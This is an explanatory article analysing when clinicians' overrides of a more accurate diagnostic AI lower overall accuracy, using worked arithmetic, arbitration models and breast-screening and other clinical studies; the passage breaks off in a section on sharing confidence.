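# When a more accurate machine makes human review harmful in a combined diagnostic system

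## The combined system and what "harmful" means

In a combined diagnostic system, two or more readers, typically a computer program and one or more clinicians, examine the same case, and a rule turns their answers into a single result. Breast screening programmes have tried several such systems. Usually a person makes the final decision so that an expert can catch the machine's mistakes, but this also allows the expert to overrule the machine when it is correct.

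*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a reading experiment at Strasbourg University Hospital. A commercial program marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women, and radiologists then reviewed the marks and could keep them, dismiss them or add their own. In one woman, the program correctly marked a cancer in each breast, but the radiologist dismissed both marks. This did not affect any patient's care because the radiologists were rereading old scans, but in live screening that woman would have received a clear result.

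In 13 of the experiment's readings, radiologists dismissed a cancer that the program had found. Review still improved accuracy overall, from 74.0% of readings correct for the program alone to 80.8% after review. The program was less accurate than the radiologists, so they had many errors to correct. When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, does the reviewer still correct more errors than they introduce, and how could a hospital tell?

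### Channels, accuracy and the true diagnosis

A channel is a machine or person that provides a diagnosis in a combined system. Its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong.

Accuracy mixes two different abilities. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the channel correctly calls ill. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly calls healthy. If p is the share of cases with the disease, then

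accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

The weighting matters a great deal. Sossavi and colleagues assume that 0.6% of women in ordinary screening have cancer. At that rate, a program that called every woman healthy would be 99.4% accurate but would miss every cancer.

All of these figures depend on the reference standard, which is the test or follow-up used to establish the true diagnosis. In Strasbourg it was pathology for the cancers and two years of normal follow-up for everyone else. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google program on mammograms from two London screening centres and followed the women for 39 months. It counted a woman as a positive case even if her cancer surfaced between screening rounds or at the next round three years later. By that standard, the combination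 of human and machine had a sensitivity of 49.2%, compared with 92.3% for the cancers that the original screening had found.

Whether the machine's answer counts as correct also depends on whether it is scored by woman or by lesion. In the London study, experts overruled the machine's decision to recall 93 women who had cancer (a recall is an invitation back for further tests). The researchers had the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the program had failed to mark the right place. In those 36 cases, the experts rejected an answer that was correct if scored by woman but wrong if scored by lesion.

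The mathematics depends mainly on whether the two channels' errors are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one channel has erred on a case doesn't change the probability that the other has too. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates, so two channels that each err on 20% of cases fail together on 4%. If both tend to err on the same difficult scans, they have correlated errors and fail together more often, up to 20% of cases if they always fail on the same ones.

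### Three layouts

The simplest way to combine a machine and a person is to let the person override any machine answer. An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's answer with a different one. The machine reads first, the reviewer sees its answer, and the reviewer's decision is final. The Strasbourg experiment worked this way.

A second layout, called arbitration, runs two channels in parallel and brings in an expert only where they disagree. British breast screening already does this with two human readers, and Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with the program. One of their centres arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, even if both readers agreed. Replacing the reader halved the number of human reads before arbitration, but it also produced more disagreement, and arbitrations rose by 142%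 at the first centre and 22% at the second.

Under deferral, the machine decides some cases by itself and sends selected ones to a human. Warren and colleagues suggest a version in which cases with very high machine confidence go straight to recall without arbitration. Trials have tested milder versions, in which the machine chooses how much human attention a case gets but people still make the decision. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the program sorted mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a program to select 1,345 cases for additional review by senior readers, who recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers.

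These layouts differ in how many of the machine's correct answers a person can reverse. A person can reverse all of them with a universal override, mainly those that conflict with the other channel's answer with arbitration, and only those the machine hands over with deferral.

### Dolgikh's model

Serge Dolgikh's workshop paper *A Robust Model for Integration of Artificial Intelligence Methods in Primary Care* (2019) models arbitration between a practitioner with accuracy A1 and a machine with accuracy A2. Both read the same case in parallel, and each reports whether the condition is present. A "cumulative function" records whether at least one of them detected it, and a "conflict function" records whether they disagree. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, an expert with accuracy A3 sees both answers and decides.

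There are two ways for this system to go wrong. Both channels may be wrong, which happens with probability (1 − A1)(1 − A2) if their errors are independent. Since there are only two possible answers, they then agree on the wrong one and the expert never hears about the case. Or exactly one channel is wrong, with probability A1(1 − A2) + A2(1 − A1), and the expert sides with it. Adding the two gives

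total error = (1 − A1)(1 − A2) + [A1(1 − A2) + A2(1 − A1)](1 − A3).

Take Dolgikh's first example, with the practitioner and the machine at 80% and the expert at 90%. Both channels are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. They conflict in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and the expert gets a tenth of those wrong, or 3.2%. Total error is 7.2%, and accuracy is 92.8%. He ran the same calculation for four areas of diagnosis:

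| Area | Practitioner | Machine | Expert | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal conditions (such as rheumatoid arthritis) | 80% | 80% | 90% | 92.8% |
| Asthma | 75% | 75% | 85% | 88.1% |
| Mammography | 90% | 90% | 95% | 98.1% |
| Common across several areas | 85% | 85% | 90% | 95.2% |

The combined system is about 8 to 13 percentage points more accurate than the practitioner alone. It is also more accurate than its own expert in every row, because agreement between independent readers is good evidence that they are right. In the first example, the two channels agree on 68% of cases and are right in about 94% of those, a higher rate than the expert would achieve alone.

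Nobody measured these combined accuracies. Dolgikh took the practitioners' error rates from reviews of diagnostic error, raising one from 13% to 20% to allow for false positives. Dolgikh also assumed that the machine was as accurate as the practitioner and that the expert was 5 or 10 percentage points more accurate. The results depend on these assumptions, and a few of them look doubtful.

He defends only independence at length. He argues that people make mistakes because they are tired or stressed, which machines never are, and that machines learn from broader data than any individual doctor sees, so the two should make different mistakes. He concedes that both could fail on rare or novel cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a substantial but incomplete overlap between the cancers that humans and the program found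 in British screening. This shows that the channels don't always fail together, but it falls well short of showing that they are independent. If they did always fail together, the channels in the first example would never conflict, the expert would have nothing to do, and accuracy would stay at 80%.

The model also assumes that the expert has the same accuracy, A3, in every conflict, whichever channel is right. Real arbiters may favour one channel. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial, the consensus panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged only by the machine, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Yet 22% of the women recalled after a machine-only flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist alone. Part of that gap could come from the panel's own strictness,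 since a panel that accepts only the most convincing machine flags will find cancer in a larger share of the women it recalls. Still, it is hard to describe the panel's behaviour with a single accuracy.

The most important assumption for human review is that the expert is more accurate than both of the other channels. Dolgikh states this assumption, but notes that machines had overtaken the best humans at chess and Go and might do so in diagnosis. If they did, the expert "could actually reverse some of the corrections made by the more accurate machine channel", and the case for having an expert would come into question. In 2019 he judged this possibility "remote", in time and in the state of technology. By 2026 people were openly disputing whether medical AI should work without a human reviewer.

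His remark is weaker than it may sound, because any imperfect expert reverses some correct answers, including the 90% expert in the first example. Review is harmful only if the reversals outnumber the corrections. An expert who is less accurate than the machine can still correct more answers than they reverse, because an arbiter sees only the disputed cases. Dolgikh (2024), in *Collaborative intelligent decision systems for safe and reliable AI-assisted medical image diagnostics*, presents the same layout again without returning to the problem. He claims that the design cuts the error at least to the square of a single channel's error. By his own earlier formula, this overstates the improvement, since the square of 20% is 4% and the system's error was 7.2%.

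### Better than what?

Dolgikh compares his system with a practitioner working alone. That baseline is natural for someone proposing to add a machine to existing practice, but choosing a different one can reverse the verdict on the same system.

Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a doctor working alone gets 800 right, with independent errors. The doctor then reviews the machine's answers and can override any of them. If the doctor corrects 40 of the machine's 100 mistakes and reverses 70 of its 900 correct answers, the combined system gets 900 + 40 − 70 = 870 cases right.

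The combined system is a success compared with the doctor alone, since it correctly diagnoses 70 more patients, but a failure compared with the machine alone, since 30 more patients would have had the right diagnosis if the doctor had left the machine's answers unchanged. A stricter test is whether the system is more accurate than either channel by itself, a property called complementarity. This system fails that test because the machine alone is more accurate. The best possible combination would pick the right answer whenever either the doctor or the machine had it. Working separately, they would both be wrong on only 20 cases, so the ceiling is 980 correct diagnoses. No real rule is likely to reach it, because that would require knowing which channel to believe every time, but the ceiling shows how much the doctor's knowledge could contribute under a better arrangement.

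The tests give different results when the machine is less accurate than the human. In Strasbourg, the program reached 74.0% alone and 80.8% with review, but the radiologists who served as first readers averaged 84.5% without the program.

A reviewer can improve specificity while sensitivity stays poor, so whether review raises or lowers accuracy can depend on how common the condition is. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked at children's abdominal X-rays for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The machine alone had a sensitivity and a specificity of 81.7% each. The radiologists had 49.7% and 77.1% alone, and 47.6% and 93% with the machine's help. If half of the children are ill, the accuracy formula gives the radiologists 63.4% alone and 70.3% with the machine, compared with 81.7% for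 the machine alone. If one in ten is ill, the assisted radiologists reach 88.5%, while the machine stays at 81.7%. The two are equally accurate when about one child in four is ill, assuming that sensitivity and specificity don't change with the mix of cases.

Human review is harmful if the combined system is less accurate than the machine would be alone. This machine-alone baseline is the relevant comparison when deciding whether to keep the reviewer, because removing the reviewer from an override system means the machine's answer always stands. Comparing the combined system with the human alone is useful for deciding whether the machine was worth installing.

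"Harmful" here refers to diagnostic accuracy, not patient outcomes. Accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the London study, experts correctly overruled the machine on 2,307 of the 3,124 occasions when it had recalled a woman without cancer. They also overturned 93 correct recalls, so they made about 25 good reversals for each bad one. But this ratio doesn't reflect that a missed cancer can be much worse for a woman than a needless recall, which usually means some worry and more tests.

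Trials can measure patient outcomes more directly by tracking interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a clean result. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers in the AI group. The trial had no group in which the AI's answer was always final, so it cannot show whether the radiologists' review helped or harmed.

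## When overrides do more harm than good

When a reviewer can override any of the machine's answers, review is more accurate than the machine alone if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Three rates determine whether it does.

The machine's error rate is e. The catch rate, h, is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the reviewer overrides. The false reversal rate, f, is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overrides. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, since only one other answer exists. The reviewer therefore corrects e·h of all cases and spoils (1 − e)·f of them:

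change in accuracy = e·h − (1 − e)·f.

This is positive only if

h/f > (1 − e)/e.

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right, meaning the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If the machine is right nine times out of ten, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one for overrides to do more good than harm.

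Take a reviewer who catches 60% of the machine's mistakes and reverses 4% of its correct answers, a ratio of 15. Here is how that reviewer does on 1,000 cases with four different machines:

| Machine's error rate | Ratio h/f needed | Errors corrected | Correct answers reversed | Net change in correct diagnoses | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 120 | 32 | +88 | 88.8% |
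| 10% | 9 | 60 | 36 | +24 | 92.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 30 | 38 | −8 | 94.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 6 | about 40 | about −34 | 95.6% |

The reviewer is as skilled in the last row as in the first, but a better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. The break-even error rate is f/(h + f), which is 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%, for this reviewer. Any machine that errs less often than that is more accurate without review. Real reviewers may work differently as the machine improves, which would change h and f, but review can become harmful even if h and f stay the same.

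Accuracy after review still rises from row to row. A hospital that upgraded its program three times and compared the combined system before and after each upgrade would see an improvement every time. To detect that review had started to reduce the number of correct diagnoses, the hospital would have to compare the combined system with the machine alone.

Catching more errors can't fully solve the problem, because the catch rate h can't exceed 100%. With the 1% machine, a reviewer who caught all ten errors would still do harm by reversing more than ten of the 990 correct answers. This reviewer catches 60% of errors, so the limit is about six reversals of correct answers, but they make about 40.

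### Override precision

The same condition has a simpler form. Override precision is the share of all overrides that turn a wrong answer into a right one. For a yes-or-no diagnosis,

override precision = e·h / [e·h + (1 − e)·f].

Override precision exceeds one half exactly when e·h is larger than (1 − e)·f, so review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. For the reviewer in the table, override precision falls from 79% with the first machine to 63%, 44% and 13% with the next three.

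Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They define "Human Correction" as the condition that, when the final decision sides with the human against the machine, the machine is more likely wrong than right. If the machine is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always follows an answer they both gave, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

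They then looked at seven sets of clinical data in which people made a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and made a final decision. Review lowered accuracy below the machine's in four of the seven, and Human Correction failed in exactly those four. Their counts allow a full calculation of e, h and f. These are the figures for one loss and one gain:

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
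| Machine's error rate (e) | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Catch rate (h) | 66% | 42% |
| False reversal rate (f) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Ratio h/f needed | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Ratio h/f achieved | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Override precision | 45% | 74% |
| Accuracy of machine alone | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy after review | 77.3% | 80.2% |

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine leads people to stop correcting it. The knee data fit that explanation poorly. The radiologists reading the knee scans caught two thirds of the machine's errors, a much larger share than the endoscopists caught, but they still made the system less accurate because they also reversed a fifth of its correct answers. The machine in the knee study was simulated, as were several of the others, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic better than they predict how any product would perform.

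The underlying argument comes from psychological testing. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a diagnostic sign, such as a pattern of test responses, is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than relying on the base rate (how common the condition is) alone. When a condition is rare, diagnosing nobody is very accurate, as with the program that calls every woman healthy, so using a less accurate test adds errors. Meehl and Rosen complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met this standard.

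An override can be treated as a positive result on a test for machine error. The base rate of error is e, the test's sensitivity is h, and its false-positive rate is f. Always accepting the machine's answer corresponds to diagnosing nobody. Override precision is then the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Vrieze's formula for this value, in the lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, has the same form as the one above. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes’ Rule for Clinicians*, works through the algebra that Meehl and Rosen only alluded to.

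*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. Someone who hears that a reviewer catches 60% of the machine's errors could easily make the same mistake and assume that about 60% of the reviewer's overrides are right. For the machine with a 1% error rate, the true figure is 13%.

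### A reviewer who ignores the machine

Some reviewers may ignore the machine's answer and enter their own diagnosis, overriding the machine whenever the two differ. The system is then exactly as accurate as the reviewer, so a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine always lowers the system's accuracy.

One might hope that the human would at least help by making different mistakes from the machine, but under this rule it makes no difference. Let d be the human's error rate and c the share of cases that both get wrong. The human corrects the cases that only the machine gets wrong, which are e − c of the total, and spoils the cases that only the human gets wrong, which are d − c. The change in accuracy is

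(e − c) − (d − c) = e − d,

and the overlap c has dropped out.

Suppose the doctor from the earlier example, who is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, ignores the machine, which is right in 900. If their errors are independent, the doctor corrects 80 of the machine's 100 mistakes but reverses 180 of its correct answers. If the doctor also errs on every case the machine gets wrong, they correct nothing and reverse 100 correct answers. Either way, the system makes 100 fewer correct diagnoses than the machine would alone. In the first case, the doctor's 80% catch rate doesn't make up for a 20% false reversal rate, because the machine has nine times as many correct answers as mistakes.

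*How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) reports a lie detection experiment that came close to this extreme. Participants could freely overrule a machine's classification, and they did so in 114 of the 215 cases where it was right (53%) and 51 of the 95 where it was wrong (54%). Overrides that are equally common on right and wrong answers carry no information about which answers are wrong. Accuracy fell from 69% for the machine alone to 49% with overrides, about the same as the 50% in the human-only condition. Participants would have done about as well if they had ignored the machine, though this doesn't prove that they did.

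### Diagnoses with many possible answers

So far, rejecting a wrong answer has automatically supplied the right one. A doctor trying to explain a patient's joint pain has many diagnoses to choose from, and may correctly see that the machine is wrong and then pick another wrong answer. Let r be the share of caught errors for which the reviewer supplies the right replacement. Then

change in accuracy = e·h·r − (1 − e)·f.

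At a 10% error rate, the reviewer from the first table overrides 60 wrong answers and 36 correct ones per 1,000 cases. If three quarters of the replacements for the wrong answers are right, review adds nine correct diagnoses, compared with 24 in the yes-or-no case. If only half are right, review loses six. It breaks even when 60% are right (r = 60%).

The rule about override precision also changes when there are many possible answers. Precision above one half still guarantees a gain, but review can help below that level too, as long as overrides correct more answers than they spoil. In the version that adds nine diagnoses, 45 of the 96 overrides correct an error, 36 spoil a correct answer, and 15 replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Override precision is therefore 47%, but review still improves accuracy.

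Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, keep the same three counts for language models answering 150 competition mathematics questions. The experiment involved no clinicians, but it distinguishes noticing an error from being able to fix it. Each model's starting answer was the one it gave most often in 16 attempts. A second method could override that answer if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When the starting answer was wrong, the right answer appeared among the original 16 attempts only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among those attempts would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

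Ma and Zhang also varied how much agreement an override required, which is roughly like telling a reviewer to be more cautious. When the second method was writing and running programs, raising the requirement from five of eight to six cut reversals from 0.67 per 100 cases to zero, and corrections only from 2.81 to 2.59. When a more accurate model did the overriding, raising the requirement from five to eight cut corrections from 9.04 per 100 cases to 0.52, and the share of overrides that fixed an error fell from 84% at seven to 54% at eight. The last figure rests on only five questions, so it is weak evidence that extreme caution makes overrides less reliable. It does suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume a reviewer who overrides less often is overriding more wisely, because caution lowers h as well as f.

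### When one mistake costs more than the other

Splitting overrides by direction helps give a missed disease more weight than a false alarm. Reviewers risk missing a disease when they dismiss a finding that the machine reported, and risk a false alarm when they add one that it did not report.

Suppose a missed disease costs k times as much as a false alarm, and let q be the probability, given everything the reviewer knows, that the patient has the disease. If the reviewer leaves the machine's positive finding in place, the expected cost is 1 − q, measured in false alarms. If the reviewer dismisses it, the expected cost is k·q. Dismissing is cheaper only if

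q < 1/(1 + k).

When a missed disease and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and again more than half of the overrides should be right. If a missed disease is 20 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. A reviewer should then dismiss a finding only if the chance that it is real is below 4.8%, which means being right in more than 95% of dismissals. Adding a finding is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 4.8%, even though most such additions will be false alarms.

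Pauker and Kassirer introduced this kind of threshold for treatment decisions in 1975, advising doctors to treat above it and withhold treatment below it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has two thresholds, and between them the doctor should order another test before deciding. Reviewers often have that option too, and a cheap follow-up test may be better than accepting or dismissing a doubtful finding.

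The London breast screening arbiters made about 25 good dismissals for each bad one, so their dismissals did more good than harm if one missed cancer is less bad than about 25 needless recalls. That comparison is a value judgement, which accuracy figures can't settle.

Overrides can also reduce total cost even when they lower accuracy. For example, the reviewer with h = 60% and f = 4% might see another 1,000 patients, of whom 110 are ill. The machine finds 100 of the ill patients and misses 10. It clears 875 of the healthy patients and raises false alarms about the other 15. A missed disease costs 20 times as much as a false alarm.

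| | Correct diagnoses | Missed diseases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 975 | 10 | 15 | 215 |
| Reviewer may add and dismiss | 951 | 8 | 41 | 201 |
| Reviewer may only add | 946 | 4 | 50 | 130 |
| Reviewer may only dismiss | 980 | 14 | 6 | 286 |

Full review reduces the number of correct diagnoses by 24 but still lowers the weighted error total from 215 to 201. Nearly all of the benefit comes from additions. The reviewer finds six of the ten missed diseases and adds 35 false alarms, which is worthwhile when one missed disease counts as much as 20 false alarms. The dismissals clear nine false alarms but lose four real diseases, so they raise accuracy and leave patients worse off. In this example, ranking the four arrangements by accuracy gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by weighted error total.

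The result depends on k, because full review does less harm than the machine alone only if a missed disease is worse than 13 false alarms. Even then, some of the gain might be available without a reviewer. Many diagnostic programs report a finding when a score passes a cutoff, so lowering the cutoff would also find more disease and raise more false alarms. If a missed disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, full review should be compared with a machine whose cutoff already reflects that, and the reviewer's improvement over that machine may be smaller.

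Overrides can also be separated by direction outside medicine. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examines a judge who received an algorithm's recommendations about cash bail. It analyses the judge's overrides separately according to whether the algorithm had recommended cash bail, and its measure of loss can give false positives and false negatives different weights. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the analysis didn't show that the judge was overriding them in the right cases.

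### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people override a formula. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, he imagined a formula that gives a professor a high probability of going to the cinema that evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard the formula, because that fact is decisive and the formula has no variable for it. A radiologist might similarly know that a scan belongs to a different patient, or that a suspicious shadow is the scar from last year's operation.

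A reviewer who overrides only for reasons like these has a false reversal rate close to zero, so even a small catch rate passes the break-even point. With the 1% machine, a reviewer who overrides it twice in 1,000 cases and is right both times adds two correct diagnoses. The reviewer from the first table catches three times as many errors but ends up with about 34 fewer correct diagnoses overall.

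This doesn't justify frequent overrides. A broken leg is convincing because nobody could reasonably doubt that it changes the prediction, but most reasons for disagreeing with a diagnostic machine are much weaker. If a lesion merely looks harmless to the reviewer, that impression comes from the same image the machine analysed, and a more accurate machine has probably made better use of it. A reviewer who treats every such impression as a broken leg will raise f quickly. Campagner and colleagues' framework includes a "Broken Leg" assumption, but it requires only that the human is sometimes right when the machine is wrong, which is true of almost any pair. Human Correction is much more demanding because it requires people to find real exceptions more often than they invent them.

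The machine's error rate, e, also limits how often a reviewer can override it and still improve accuracy. A reviewer can't correct more errors than the machine makes, so if they override a share o of all cases, override precision can't be higher than e/o. Review can therefore raise accuracy only if o is less than 2e. For the 1% machine, that means fewer than 20 overrides per 1,000 cases, but the reviewer from the first table makes about 46. Staying under the limit doesn't guarantee an improvement. With the 5% machine, the same reviewer overrides 68 answers per 1,000, below the limit of 100, and still loses a net eight correct diagnoses.

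## Whether a less accurate expert can still add accuracy

A less accurate reviewer who simply enters their own diagnosis always lowers the system's accuracy, but the expert in Dolgikh's arbitration model doesn't always do so. That expert decides only the disputed cases, and can be more accurate than the machine on those despite being less accurate overall.

Arbitration and the machine-alone baseline give different diagnoses only when the practitioner and the expert both reject the machine's answer. Let the practitioner's accuracy be A1, the machine's A2 and the expert's A3, with independent errors. Arbitration then corrects (1 − A2)·A1·A3 of all cases, where the machine is wrong and both humans are right. It spoils A2·(1 − A1)·(1 − A3), where the machine is right and both humans are wrong. The first quantity is larger if

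[A1/(1 − A1)] × [A3/(1 − A3)] > A2/(1 − A2).

In words, the expert helps as long as the practitioner's odds times the expert's odds exceed the machine's odds. A practitioner who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, and a 90% expert has odds of 9. Their product is 36, so the machine must be right more than 36 times for every mistake, or in over 97.3% of cases, before the expert does harm. The same calculation for Dolgikh's four areas gives these limits:

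| Area | Practitioner's odds | Expert's odds | Product | Expert's own accuracy | Machine accuracy above which the expert harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal conditions | 4 | 9 | 36 | 90% | 97.3% |
| Asthma | 3 | 5.7 | 17 | 85% | 94.4% |
| Mammography | 9 | 19 | 171 | 95% | 99.4% |
| Common across several areas | 5.7 | 9 | 51 | 90% | 98.1% |

A less accurate expert can therefore still add accuracy. In the asthma row, the expert stops adding accuracy only when the machine's error rate falls to a little over a third of the expert's, and in the mammography row, to about a ninth. If the machine in the first row only matched the expert's 90% accuracy, arbitration would still raise accuracy to 95.4%.

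An expert who is less accurate than the machine can still add accuracy when another human has already disagreed with the machine's answer, because the machine is less reliable in those cases. A machine that is 95% accurate is right 19 times for every mistake. When a practitioner who is 80% accurate disagrees with it, the machine is right only 4.75 times for every mistake, or 82.6% of the time, so an expert who is 90% accurate can improve on it.

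If the 90% expert read every case and ignored the machine, they would override 90% of its mistakes (the catch rate) and 10% of its correct answers (the false reversal rate), a ratio of 9. With arbitration, two people must disagree with the machine to override it. The catch rate falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, but the false reversal rate falls much further, to 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The ratio rises to 36, above the 19 needed to improve on a 95% machine.

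### When the humans make the same mistakes

All of this depends on independent errors, a strong assumption for two doctors with similar training looking at the same scan. A simpler condition holds even without independence. Arbitration replaces the machine's answer with the expert's only on disputed cases, so it is more accurate than the machine alone exactly when the expert is right on more of those cases than the machine is.

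This example has 1,000 cases, a machine that is 95% accurate, a practitioner who is 80% accurate and an expert who is 90% accurate. The machine and the practitioner still err independently of each other in both versions below, but in the second version the expert tends to make the same mistakes as the practitioner.

| | Cases | Right with an independent expert | Right with a correlated expert |
|---|---|---|---|
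| Practitioner and machine both right | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| Only the practitioner wrong | 190 | 171 (90%) | 133 (70%) |
| Only the machine wrong | 40 | 36 (90%) | 38 (95%) |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 967 | 931 |

The system is 96.7% accurate when errors are independent, which is better than the machine alone. With correlated errors, its accuracy drops to 93.1%, and removing the expert would add 19 correct diagnoses, because the second expert is right on 171 of the 230 disputed cases (74%) and the machine is right on 190.

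The problem might not show up in the second expert's overall accuracy. They could still be right on 90% of all 1,000 cases, by getting about 95% of the undisputed ones right. They even catch more of the machine's mistakes than the independent expert does. They fail because the practitioner is wrong in most disputes, and the expert is weak on those cases. If the expert still caught 95% of the machine's mistakes, they would have to catch at least 80% of the practitioner's to avoid doing harm.

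Overlap between the practitioner's mistakes and the machine's also matters, because the expert never sees the mistakes they share and so cannot correct them. In the example, where their errors are independent, the practitioner shares 10 of the machine's 50 mistakes. If the expert is right on 90% of disputes of either kind, arbitration keeps its advantage until the practitioner shares about 31. If the practitioner shared all 50, the expert would see only cases that the machine had right, so overruling the machine would always add a mistake.

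Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, model both kinds of overlap. Their "tree" is arbitration with an ordinary second reader, in place of a senior expert, as the tie-breaker. They measure overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than their accuracies would produce by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two humans are each 80% accurate, and the machine errs independently of both, their formulas give these limits:

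| Kappa between the two humans | Machine accuracy above which the tie-breaker harms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% |
| 0.3 | 88.7% |
| 0.5 | 85.7% |
| 1 | 80.0% |

At a kappa of 1, the second human always agrees with the first, so the system is only as accurate as one 80% reader. Even moderate agreement removes more than half of the margin.

Berger and colleagues then applied the tree to six existing sets of human and machine judgements. Two came from dermatologists looking for melanoma in 100 images each, and the others covered deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three humans, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was always less accurate than the machine alone, even for rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than the people.

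If anything, the comparison favored the tree, because the researchers set the machine's cutoff wherever the tree did best. Humans agreed with each other more than with the machine in five of the six sets. Given the measured overlap, the researchers' model correctly predicted that the tree would beat three humans and lose to the machine in all six.

This is the best evidence here against relying on the independence formula, but it isn't conclusive for Dolgikh's design. The tie-breakers were no better than the first readers, while his expert is better by 5 or 10 points. But the tie-breakers never saw anyone else's answer, whereas Dolgikh's expert sees both answers and could easily lean towards the human colleague.

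### The best rule for combining votes

Arbitration is one rule among many, and a different rule might get more out of the same people. For independent yes-or-no votes, the best rule is known. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing Group Judgmental Accuracy in the Presence of Interdependencies*, showed that each voter's weight should be the logarithm of their odds:

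weight = ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the voter's accuracy. The group then chooses the answer with the larger total weight. Logarithms appear because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms does the same job as multiplying.

A machine that is 95% accurate gets a weight of 2.94, a 90% accurate expert 2.20, and an 80% accurate practitioner 1.39. Neither human outweighs the machine, but their combined weight is 3.58, so they should overrule it when they both disagree with it. Arbitration follows this rule because it always ends with the answer that two of the three would give. No other way of combining these three votes is more accurate until the machine's accuracy passes 97.3%. Above that, the machine's weight exceeds the other two combined, and the best rule is to ignore both humans.

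With only two voters, the more accurate one has the larger weight and wins every disagreement. A single human who is less accurate than the machine and gives only a yes or a no therefore never changes the best decision, even if their errors are independent of the machine's. This is why the doctor in the earlier sections, who could override the machine in every case, was unlikely to improve accuracy, and why adding a second human makes a large difference.

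The result assumes that illness and health are equally likely beforehand and that each voter detects both equally well. If the disease is rare, a weaker human can still add accuracy by dismissing some of the machine's flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the machine correctly classifies 95% of the ill patients and 95% of the healthy ones. It flags 95 ill patients and 45 healthy ones. An independent human who is 80% accurate in both groups, and who may only dismiss flags, would clear 36 of the false alarms and lose 19 of the real cases. That is a net gain of 17 correct diagnoses, but it does more harm than good if a missed disease is worse than about two false alarms. If the same human could also flag patients the machine had cleared, they would find four of the five ill patients it missed and raise 171 new false alarms.

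Extra information can't lower the best achievable accuracy, a point for which David Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) is the standard reference. Someone who knows how reliable each source is can always ignore the new one and do as well as before. So these examples don't show that the human's opinion is bad in itself. If accuracy falls when a human joins, the rule for using the human's answer must be at fault.

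In the correlated example, the expert sides with the practitioner against the machine in 95 disputes and is wrong in 57 of them. A hospital that knew this could restore 95% accuracy by keeping the machine's answers, but it would then be paying for expert opinions that never change a diagnosis. Blackwell's result also applies to an ideal decision-maker, and a tired radiologist given one more opinion may use all of the available information less well.

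### Sharing confidence

People usually have some sense of how sure they are of an answer. A doctor may be sure about one scan and close to guessing on the next, so a less accurate doctor can still help, even without a third voter. When the machine only slightly favors one answer and the doctor is confident in the other, the system should sometimes use the doctor's answer.

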